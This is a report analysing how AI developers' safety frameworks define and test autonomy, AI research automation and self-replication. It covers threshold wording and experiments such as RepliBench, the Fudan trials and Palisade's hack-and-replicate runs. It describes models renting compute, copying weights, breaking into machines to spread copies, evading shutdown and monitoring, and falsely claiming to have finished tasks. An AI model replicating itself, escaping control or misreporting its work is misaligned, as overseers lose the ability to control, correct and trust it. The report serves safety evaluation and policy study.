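# How AI developers measure autonomy and AI research automation for safety thresholds

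## What the categories of autonomy and AI research automation stand for

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out the precautions it will take depending on what its models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

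Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of the levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others restrict what users can get from the model or what the model can do unsupervised.

On September 1, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the designation meant that it needed stronger safeguards.

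Autonomy and AI research automation are much broader and less concrete categories than cybersecurity, where one can name the attacker, the target and the damage. Autonomy is the ability to pursue a long task in a real setting without human help. AI research automation means AI doing the work of AI researchers and engineers; the frameworks call it AI R&D, ML R&D (for machine learning) or AI self-improvement. Neither is a harm in itself, since a model could work alone for a week or devise a better way to train its successor without yet having hurt anyone.

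### Two fears

One fear is that an AI system could act and persist outside human control. The simplest form of this is autonomous replication, in which a model obtains money and computers, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Anthropic's first policy (2023) described how such systems could spread and, because methods for steering AI are imperfect, act against the wishes of their designers and users. This could cause a catastrophe even if nobody intended one.

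Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) instead treats replication as a misuse risk. Someone with bad intentions could start the model, and because the model can acquire its own resources, a shortage of resources would no longer limit the scale of the harm.

An AI system can be out of control without escaping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety without copying itself to a rented server.

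The other fear is that AI systems will do AI research and speed up progress, so that every other danger arrives sooner. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that new capabilities and risks could emerge so fast that its existing oversight would fail to identify and contain them. Google is also concerned about theft, because whoever obtained a model that could fully automate AI research, and had enough computing power, might soon reach abilities far beyond those in the rest of Google's framework.

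Either of these fears could come true without the other. A model could speed up research while obeying every instruction and staying on the company's servers, and a model that is bad at research could still keep copies of itself running on rented machines. Both fears apply when an untrustworthy system does the research, because Anthropic expects that AI might by then produce much of the analysis used to judge risk.

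Acceleration is also unusual because developers want the ability that could cause it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes "building an automated AI researcher" in the first of the company's three main goals. No developer has a comparable plan to build a model that helps amateurs make nerve gas. OpenAI would therefore reach a threshold for research automation by carrying out its own plan, and somebody has to notice when a model reaches it.

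### How developers have sorted the categories

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold for replication but not for AI research. A model would need the next tier of safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to replicate, which Anthropic defined as passing half of a short list of tasks. The policy mentioned automated AI research only in some early guesses about later tiers.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put both fears in one category, "model autonomy". The other three categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model could reach the top level of autonomy by surviving and copying itself in the wild, by stealing its own weights, or by doing AI research with no human involved. OpenAI reasoned that autonomy was a prerequisite for both self-improvement and escape. However, readers could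 not tell from a single rating which danger a model posed.

Google DeepMind treated autonomy and machine learning research as separate domains from the start, in its May 2024 framework. The autonomy domain had a capability level for a model that can rent hardware and sustain copies of itself.

Over the following year, all three companies gave replication less weight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically require safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication ability at the original level called for the stricter tier. The same revision added a threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dropped the autonomy domain and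 added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control.

OpenAI split up its "model autonomy" category in April 2025. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds and safeguards. Autonomous replication and "long-range autonomy" became research categories. OpenAI studies these but set no thresholds for them because it judged that the threat models were not yet mature enough.

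Anthropic and OpenAI explained the demotion by citing how dangerous the tested level was and how well anyone understood the threat. Neither company argued that replication was impossible or harmless, so reading the demotion as a reassuring test result would be a mistake.

Loss of control has since returned in other forms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, puts machine learning research and misalignment in one domain, though the previous version listed them separately. A model reaches the lowest level in this domain when it has enough stealth and awareness of its surroundings that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control, and the higher levels are about research. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 keeps two thresholds, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research in fields such as energy, robotics,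 weapons and AI itself. OpenAI's arrangement may change again, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

Other developers divide these categories differently, so two companies that both report on "autonomy" may well be measuring different things. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft includes automated AI research under "advanced autonomy", while Magic, a developer of coding models, lists replication as a separate threat. Meta treats automated AI research as an enabling capability to consider when estimating how dangerous a model could become in other respects, rather than as a threat in itself. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists both self-replication and self-improvement as possible sources of a single risk,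 loss of control.

### Standing in for hazards that nobody has listed

The usual reason for keeping such broad categories, rather than just listing the dangerous things a model might do, is that any list is incomplete. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its own list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A test for help with bioweapons won't detect a model's ability to cause a different kind of disaster, but a test of general ability might. Google DeepMind originally argued for an autonomy level on similar grounds, saying that the risks were "difficult-to-predict" and that a model that adapts could do harm by many means.

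The argument for the research automation category is more specific. Faster AI research brings forward any dangers that AI research would eventually have produced, whether or not a developer has listed them. Google therefore calls these abilities a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could contribute to harm through misuse, misalignment or structural change in society. Anthropic says that AI R&D alone could make every other threat in its table "(and more)" develop very quickly.

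Anthropic also uses AI research as a stand-in for research in other fields. Its threshold covers several fields, but for now it evaluates only AI research, reasoning that this work probably suits the models' current strengths and is easier to assess. It is reasonable to expect AI research to be automated first, but the approach would fail if automation came first in a field nobody was testing.

One objection to all this is that "autonomy" is too broad a category to specify a particular threat. With a bioweapons threshold, an evaluator can ask who would use the model, which steps stop them today, and whether the model removes those obstacles. The evaluator has no equivalent questions to ask about autonomy. Microsoft's "high" level, for instance, includes completing generalist tasks worth several days of human labour, which describes a useful office assistant as well as a dangerous model. *Responsible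 Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a related criticism of Anthropic's early pass mark for replication. That mark required a model to complete half of the tasks, each at least once in ten tries, which the paper calls "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk".

OpenAI's 2025 criteria put this objection into practice. The company tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, it can identify a causal path to severe harm and build tests that closely measure the potential for that harm. Under these criteria, OpenAI removed replication from its tracked list. However, the criteria favour hazards that people already understand, and the general category existed to catch the others. OpenAI responded by keeping replication under study, with the option of tracking it later.

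Some hazards require very little autonomy. A chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen just by answering questions, while the person carries out the work. OpenAI's 2023 levels for persuasion concerned how convincing a model's writing and conversation were, and did not require the model to pursue a plan. A model with a low autonomy rating could therefore still pose either danger. OpenAI made its 2023 precautions depend on a rise in any one category, because abilities in different areas do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

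General categories are therefore a poor replacement for specific ones, but they can still add something, depending largely on the safeguard attached. A developer can justify tighter security around model weights without knowing which hazard comes next, because preventing theft is useful whatever the thief might have done with them. OpenAI requires security safeguards at its lower self-improvement threshold, and Google recommends them at its research levels. It would be much harder to design a filter on users' requests, or to decide that a risk has become acceptable, from a category that names no particular harm.

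### From harm to decision

Measuring "autonomy" poses a problem long familiar in psychological and educational testing. Researchers can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, as they can height, so they build a test and then have to show that its scores follow the trait. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the concept or by rewarding something outside it, as when a mathematics exam full of long word problems ends up measuring reading.

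OpenAI makes a demand of this kind when it requires that tests "closely track" the potential for harm, though it does not use the term. It describes its automated tests as proxies, or measurable stand-ins for a capability that nobody can measure directly.

Between the feared harm and the company's decision there are several such substitutions. Anthropic's 2023 treatment of replication shows all of them in one document:

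| Link | Replication in Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| Harm | AI systems spread and act against their designers' intent, causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Category | Autonomy and replication |
| Worded threshold | Early signs of an ability to self-replicate |
| Test | Five sample computer tasks, each meant to take a human expert roughly 2–8 hours |
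| Score | Share of tasks that the model completes at least once in ten tries |
| Decision | At half or more, pause training unless the next tier of security is in place |

Validity can fail at any of these links. One of the five tasks, adding a feature to a web-programming toolkit, was ordinary coding. The tasks that used cloud accounts left out the work of paying for a computer, because the accounts came with money already in them. A better test would fix that link but not the earlier ones. Even a perfect measurement of replication would measure the wrong capability if replication is the wrong thing to fear, or if the real danger is a model that sabotages its developer from within. Anthropic planned its tests for misuse in a similar order, from threat models to capabilities to evaluations, and acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer".

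Since 2023, developers have tied their decisions about thresholds less closely to test results. In 2024, Anthropic dropped prespecified tests because they could miss emerging risks or trigger too early, and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough below each threshold. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group weighs test scores together with other evidence and advises the company's leadership. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Developers can use this kind of judgment to correct for a bad test, but also to excuse an unwelcome score. The judgment matters because, under Google's framework, a model assessed as below every level counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

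## What the thresholds say and what each would require measuring

Each framework describes its thresholds for AI research automation in only a few sentences, so small differences in wording determine what would count as evidence. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google's from version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026.

OpenAI plans to rewrite its framework, which may change the thresholds it set in April 2025. It announced the plan in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security, but did not mention the self-improvement thresholds. The 2025 text was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared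 Astra's research skills with the "High" level for self-improvement.

The three companies have seven conditions in total. Some are about AI replacing researchers, one is about AI helping them, and the rest are about AI progress getting faster.

| Subject | Developer and level | Condition | Could it apply before AI progress speeds up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | Anthropic, first condition | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Yes |
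| Replacing people | Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Yes |
| Replacing people | OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Yes |
| Helping people | OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Yes, in principle |
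| Faster progress | Anthropic, second condition | AI progress doubles its rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Only if Anthropic forecasts the doubling |
| Faster progress | Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | No |
| Faster progress | OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | The model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | No |

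### Replacing people

To observe full replacement directly, a company would have to give AI systems a team's whole job, including choosing the questions, interpreting ambiguous results and deciding when to abandon a failing experiment. It would then have to compare several months of their output with what the people would have produced. Otherwise, it has to infer whether AI systems could replace the team from tasks that stand in for parts of the job, or from trials in which AI systems run single projects alone.

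These conditions can give early warning. Anthropic's covers models that "would be able to" replace its research staff, so a model could meet it before replacing anyone.

However, full replacement is a strict standard. If AI systems did 95% of a company's research and people did the rest, research might move much faster, but the systems would not have replaced the staff. Conversely, AI systems that matched the staff's output at four times the price would meet Anthropic's condition without speeding up research. They would still matter, because a company can start more copies of a model much faster than it can hire scientists.

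Anthropic's and Google's conditions also differ on cost. If a team costs $10 million a year and an AI system costs $40 million to do the same work, the system is cheap enough to meet Anthropic's condition but not Google's, which requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". A fall in the price of computing could make a model meet Google's condition even if the model had not improved. An evaluator would have to decide which costs to include, such as failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

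Google's phrase "any team of researchers" could mean any one team or every team. Under the first reading, a model could qualify by taking over the work of the most routine group in the company, and one successful trial would be enough to show this. The second reading is close to Anthropic's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers, and one successful trial would be little evidence that a model meets it.

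OpenAI offers a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as one definition of "fully automated AI R&D", but it sets no price limit for the agent and does not define "superhuman". The word could mean better than a typical scientist or better than the best one, and at every part of the job or only overall. Even a brilliant scientist may depend on engineers to keep a large training run going, so an agent that met this definition might not fully automate AI R&D.

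OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with laws in California and the EU, is somewhat more specific. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a model that is better than "the most expert humans" at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. To fit the description, the model must also be stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect an attempt to evade human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

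### Helping people

OpenAI's High level is the only one of the seven conditions that treats AI as an assistant. To apply it literally, OpenAI would need to know how much its researchers get done with the model, and how much they would get done if each had 2024 tools and a good human engineer instead. The second quantity is hypothetical, but OpenAI could estimate it with a trial that gave some researchers the model and others an extra engineer. Both groups would need to give up the AI tools they have come to rely on since 2024.

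The 2024 baseline also gets harder to use over time, because researchers who joined in 2026 have no 2024 record at OpenAI and longer-serving researchers now work on different problems. The word "every" is another difficulty, since a model might greatly help researchers who write code all day but do little for those who mostly think about theory. OpenAI does not explain whether a large average gain would meet the threshold.

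The available evidence is far from this comparison. In September 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. That seems to be more work than one assistant per researcher would do, but the High level is about impact, and agents may spend many of those days on experiments that nobody would have paid an engineer to run.

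The other figure comes from a test in which models debug real research experiments that went wrong at OpenAI. Astra scored 78%. OpenAI described this as below its "indicative threshold" for High, a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached that level. The amount of work suggests that OpenAI's models may be past High, but the debugging score suggests that they haven't reached it. Neither figure compares researchers who have an AI assistant with researchers who have a human one.

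### Faster progress

To show that progress has sped up, a company needs a measure of progress, a normal rate to compare with, and enough time to tell a trend from a lucky release. It also needs some reason to think that AI caused the speedup, rather than additional chips or staff.

OpenAI's threshold specifies the largest speedup. Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, and its example of the faster pace is one generation in four weeks, which implies a normal interval of about 20 weeks. At the faster pace, OpenAI would produce about six generations in half a year. OpenAI does not explain how to judge whether another pair of models is as far apart as o1 and o3, or how many months count as "several".

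Google's condition is that AI progress has accelerated "substantially" from "historical rates", but Google gives no number and does not specify which period those rates come from. Two careful people with the same data could therefore disagree about whether a model qualifies.

Anthropic's threshold is more exact. It requires the rate of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would, and one of the baselines has to span at least three generations of models. It also has the lowest standard for causation, because automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, whereas the other two frameworks require the faster progress to result from the model.

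OpenAI's lagging indicator and Google's acceleration level can only be met after progress has sped up. By the time OpenAI could confirm several months of fivefold progress, it would already have the models that this progress produced. Anthropic's condition can be met earlier because it covers a doubling that the company observes "or expect[s]", although an expected doubling is easier to dispute than an observed one.

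Google's wording fits its concern about theft poorly. The acceleration level depends on what has already happened through a model's use, so a model that could greatly speed up research would not qualify while unused, even though a thief could use it for that purpose.

Google's framework partly deals with this. It provides for "alert thresholds", set slightly below the main levels, to give warning before the next full assessment. Google also doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does, so it treats its own experience as evidence of what a model can add. That is reasonable as long as Google quickly starts using its best models. Google expects acceleration to come from several models built into a workflow, which a test of one model on its own could miss.

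### How Anthropic's wording changed

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

The entry-level researcher threshold gave evaluators a concrete comparison, because they could ask whether a model could do what a new employee does in the first few months. But by February 2026, Anthropic was finding the comparison hard to apply. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

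Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced the comparison to a junior employee with a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This was a much higher bar, and it required measuring how fast a whole field is advancing rather than what a model can do.

Readers noticed that the sentence could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, published that April, Anthropic specified that it meant the first.

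The two readings can give opposite answers because research also needs computing power for experiments, and a scientist who has ideas twice as fast may wait longer for chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity then makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress requires a fourfold gain in productivity. Under that assumption, a company whose researchers were twice as productive would have crossed the threshold if it refers to productivity, but would be well short of it if it refers to progress. A staff survey about time saved would be direct evidence of productivity but only indirect evidence of progress.

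Anthropic settled another ambiguity in version 3.4, in July. A large speedup from AI does not count if something else slows progress enough to keep the overall rate flat. The actual rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without them.

Let *r* be the actual rate of progress, *c* the rate expected without AI's help, and *h* the fastest past rate. The threshold is reached when *r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*). Suppose *h* is 1, and a chip shortage would have cut *c* to 0.5, but AI tools keep *r* at 1. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold has not been reached because *r* would have to be at least 2.

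Anthropic reasons that in such a case the trend might well continue rather than accelerate, and it intends the threshold to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI builds better AI at a growing pace. The threshold could therefore miss a very large increase in AI's contribution, which would only show up in the overall rate of progress once the shortage eased. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By then it had worded the progress condition three different ways in less than five months.

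### One laboratory under three frameworks

In a hypothetical but plausible intermediate stage, AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, people still choose the projects, and AI progress is 1.4 times as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much.

Under Anthropic's policy, the laboratory is probably below the threshold, because its progress is 1.4 times the old rate rather than double. That would change if the company expected a doubling soon. Whether the models meet the replacement condition is less clear, because it depends on why people still choose the projects. If the reason is that the models choose badly, they cannot replace the whole staff. But the models might already be able to do the whole job if people choose the projects out of habit, or because managers want to stay in charge. To find out, the company would have to let the models choose some projects.

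Under OpenAI's framework, the laboratory has probably reached High. On the square-root assumption, progress at 1.4 times the old rate means researchers are about twice as productive, which is roughly the gain one might hope for from giving each of them a good assistant. If progress is instead proportional to productivity, each researcher gets only 40% more done, and the case for High is weaker. The laboratory is far from the lagging indicator for Critical, because a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would still take about 14, and the indicator requires four. The example also contains no evidence of a superhuman scientist.

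It is unclear whether the laboratory has reached Google's acceleration level. The laboratory has used AI to speed up its work, and 40% faster is arguably "substantially" faster, but Google has not specified how large a speedup counts. The automation level depends on whether AI can do all of a team's work, which can't be determined from the share of code AI writes across the laboratory.

The consequences of reaching each threshold would also differ. Reaching Anthropic's threshold would trigger no new requirements. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at High. At the acceleration level, Google recommends protecting model weights to security level 3 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Google would also require a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk work.

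The 90% figure can't establish whether a threshold has been met under any of the three frameworks. None of the companies mentions the share of code in its thresholds. This omission is reasonable, because a laboratory can raise that share by generating a lot of code it would not otherwise have written, or by automating typing when the real delay is waiting for experiments to finish. The share is easy to measure, but it could support a claim about assistance or replacement only alongside evidence of what people would have done without the AI.

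If progress in the same laboratory rose to three times the old rate, Anthropic's threshold would apply as long as automation was a plausible cause. Google's acceleration level would almost certainly apply too, but OpenAI's lagging indicator still would not.

### Is OpenAI's Critical level too late?

That gap is central to a May 2026 critique, which argues that OpenAI's Critical level would take effect too late and that nobody could measure it. The critic takes "several months" to mean six, which at five times the normal speed would bring 30 months' worth of progress before OpenAI could confirm that the model had reached the level. Even this figure is generous, because it assumes that the speed of progress jumps immediately to five times normal and stays there. The critic also thinks the leading indicator would not help much, because a model would meet it only once it was already better at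 AI research than the best humans.

The critic points out that OpenAI has no metric for a "generational" improvement and no test for a superhuman scientist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests. The critic also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training methods doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold uncertainty in one of the best-measured trends in the field. The critic suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error.

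That last step goes too far. Five is more than three, and a measurement error that affected 2024 and the later period equally would partly cancel out when OpenAI compared them. The two complaints are also in tension. A lower multiple such as Anthropic's would be reached earlier, but a doubling is harder to distinguish from noise than a fivefold increase. A company that relies on the rate of progress therefore has to give up some warning time or some certainty.

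The critic proposes a different measure, under which OpenAI would halt development once a model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months. This is roughly how long the critic thinks a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference. The rule would be much easier to check, but it would work only if success on long test tasks indicates an ability to automate research. The critic concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and values the advance commitment more than the number.

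The best reply is that OpenAI doesn't have to wait for several months of fivefold progress before it acts. It describes High as an "earlier milestone", by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will demand. Its framework also calls for extreme caution with models that it forecasts will reach Critical, and its internal advisory group can order deeper testing of a model that seems to be getting close.

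Events in August 2026 partly support this reply. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, but it tightened security, suspended many of the model's workloads and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The Hugging Face breach was part of the reason, so the threshold alone may not explain how strongly the company reacted.

The reply answers the complaint about timing better than the complaint about measurement. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can watch a model break into a well-protected system, and one clear success is strong evidence. The early warning for self-improvement depends on identifying High, which requires either comparing the model with a hypothetical human assistant or forecasting a rate that OpenAI has not defined. High also requires only security controls, while Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has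 specified adequate safeguards. Recognising Critical late would therefore delay a much stronger response than the one already in place.

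## Tests of whether a model could sustain and copy itself

Autonomous replication is in one respect easier to test than research automation, because an evaluator can tell a model to set up a copy of itself and then check whether the copy works. But much of the danger depends on what a model could do outside a laboratory, where it would have to pay for or take over real machines and avoid people trying to shut it down. So evaluators have mostly broken replication into steps and tested these in isolated computer systems.

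### The first tasks

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran an early set of tests for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also includes coping with unfamiliar obstacles. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, and tested them on 12 tasks ranging from finding a piece of text to training a language model further. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), an agent would have to complete almost all of the tasks to count as capable of replication.

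The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models. They also expected that further training could turn existing models into much better agents, even if that training did not target replication. The result therefore applied only to the models and tools tested, and might not hold for long.

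### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a larger set of tests, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining money or computing power; getting hold of the model's own weights, which a developer normally guards; installing and starting a copy on another machine; and persisting, which means keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control for a long time.

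AISI worked backwards from these abilities to design 20 families of tasks. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. In one family, the model signs up for a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it tries to get past security measures of varying strength and copy weights to a different server. In a third, it must deploy a copy of itself that can then do the same task.

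AISI tested seven models and scored them by "pass@10", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest variants.

This scoring method is generous, because a model that completes a task in only 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). If replication took four independent steps of that difficulty, the model would complete all four about 7% of the time with ten tries at each step, but only about once in 40,000 times with one try at each. Which figure applies depends on whether the model can retry after a failure. It can fill in a sign-up form again, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert the security team.

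The models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a bank-style identity check, often submitting ID cards crudely drawn from simple shapes. They also struggled to get past more realistic protections around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

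Some low scores may understate what models can do. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, skip steps that seemed unethical, and refuse to continue after noticing that the setting was simulated.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave newer results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at running copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The average success rate is a poor guide to whether they could, because it can keep rising while models still fail at one essential step.

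### The Fudan claims

Four months before RepliBench appeared, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems could already replicate. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The system built on Meta's model copied itself in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's did so in nine of ten. OpenAI and Google had reported very low replication risk from models that ranked higher on public leaderboards.

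The Fudan team told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and started it in the folder that held its own code and weights. The system had to identify its own components, start a second copy of the model and connect the surrounding software to it, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. In three trials, the system built on Meta's model failed to find a way to copy itself. One system ended its own trial by shutting down the model that was running it.

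A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems, of which 11 succeeded at least once. A system succeeded if it made a working copy of itself on "a target device which it has access to". The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

Critics usually object that the researchers supplied the hard parts. The systems did not have to steal their weights, pay for a machine or hide from anyone. Even in a trial of "shutdown avoidance", the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and told the system to copy itself first.

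This objection is right about most of what was missing, but it is weaker on weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so copying one does not require stealing its weights. The Fudan experiments showed that some of these models could run a copy of themselves if they already had a suitable machine, but not that they could get or keep such a machine. RepliBench also set a higher standard for running copies, so a model could pass the Fudan test and still do badly in that part of RepliBench.

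### Breaking in and copying in one run

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Palisade, describes a harder test. Models had to break into a second machine before copying anything to it, and a run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The success rate rose from 6% of runs with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs.

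The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The Qwen models copied themselves, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate trial, this model spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene again.

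The researchers had set up the test in ways that made copying easier. Each target had a single, easy security flaw, no further defences, and login details stored where a real application would rarely keep them. The model had the target's address, and the target had the expensive chips needed to run a copy. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that outside experts worried less about runaway AI than about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking.

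| Part of replication | RepliBench (2025) | Fudan experiments | Palisade experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Models rented machines and moved cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check | Researchers supplied the machine | Models took over a weakly protected machine that researchers had chosen |
| Weights | Models struggled against realistic protections | Researchers supplied them | Researchers supplied them |
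| Running copies | Models struggled with the harder tasks | Two systems succeeded in 5 and 9 of 10 trials; later, 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once | Up to 81% of runs succeeded |
| Persisting | Models struggled | Researchers staged a shutdown, but nobody hunted for the copies | Nobody tried to remove the copies |

### What a pass or a failure shows

AISI designed RepliBench mainly to provide evidence that a model cannot replicate itself. AISI reasons that a model that cannot perform all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, while one that can might still not manage the whole process.

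In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 broke into the target in every run that it did not refuse and copied the weights in 86% of them, but it produced a working copy in only 16%. An evaluator who had tested only the break-in and the file transfer would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to copy itself. In the real world, the model would also have to carry out the steps in order, without attracting attention, and recover from its own earlier mistakes.

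The first half of AISI's reasoning depends on whether the model has any way around the step it fails. A model that can't forge an ID card to get computing power could still pay in cryptocurrency, take over someone else's machine or find a human accomplice, so failing the identity check is weak evidence that it couldn't copy itself. Failing to steal well-guarded weights is stronger evidence, because a closed model has no obvious substitute for its own weights. It could install an open-weight model instead, as Claude did in the Palisade experiment, but then a different and probably weaker system would be spreading.

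A model can also fail because of the test conditions. Air and colleagues found that when runs failed late in the process, the model had typically run out of working memory for text, or a file transfer had taken too long. They did not adapt their software to particular models or train any model for the task, but a determined attacker could do both.

### From copies to large-scale harm

METR proposed a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. Air and colleagues describe the threat as coming from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Besides copying themselves, these agents must pay their own running costs or keep finding machines to take over, while people try to remove them.

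In the Palisade experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become about a thousand in ten hours. That growth would stop when the copies ran out of suitable machines. Few servers on the internet have the right chips, and Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

Copies that rented their machines would need an income. Air and colleagues estimate the price of renting the chip that runs the smaller Qwen models at $1–2 an hour, or about $9,000–18,000 a year. Ten thousand copies would need roughly $90–175 million a year just to keep running, and they would have to compete for that money with people using the same models.

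A large population of copies could still do little damage if each could only send spam. AISI considers outcomes ranging from a minor annoyance to costly cyberattacks, and notes that the harm may be especially hard to reverse. Replication is therefore better understood as multiplying and prolonging the harm a model can already do. This partly supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to give replication less weight, but both companies made those decisions before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured.

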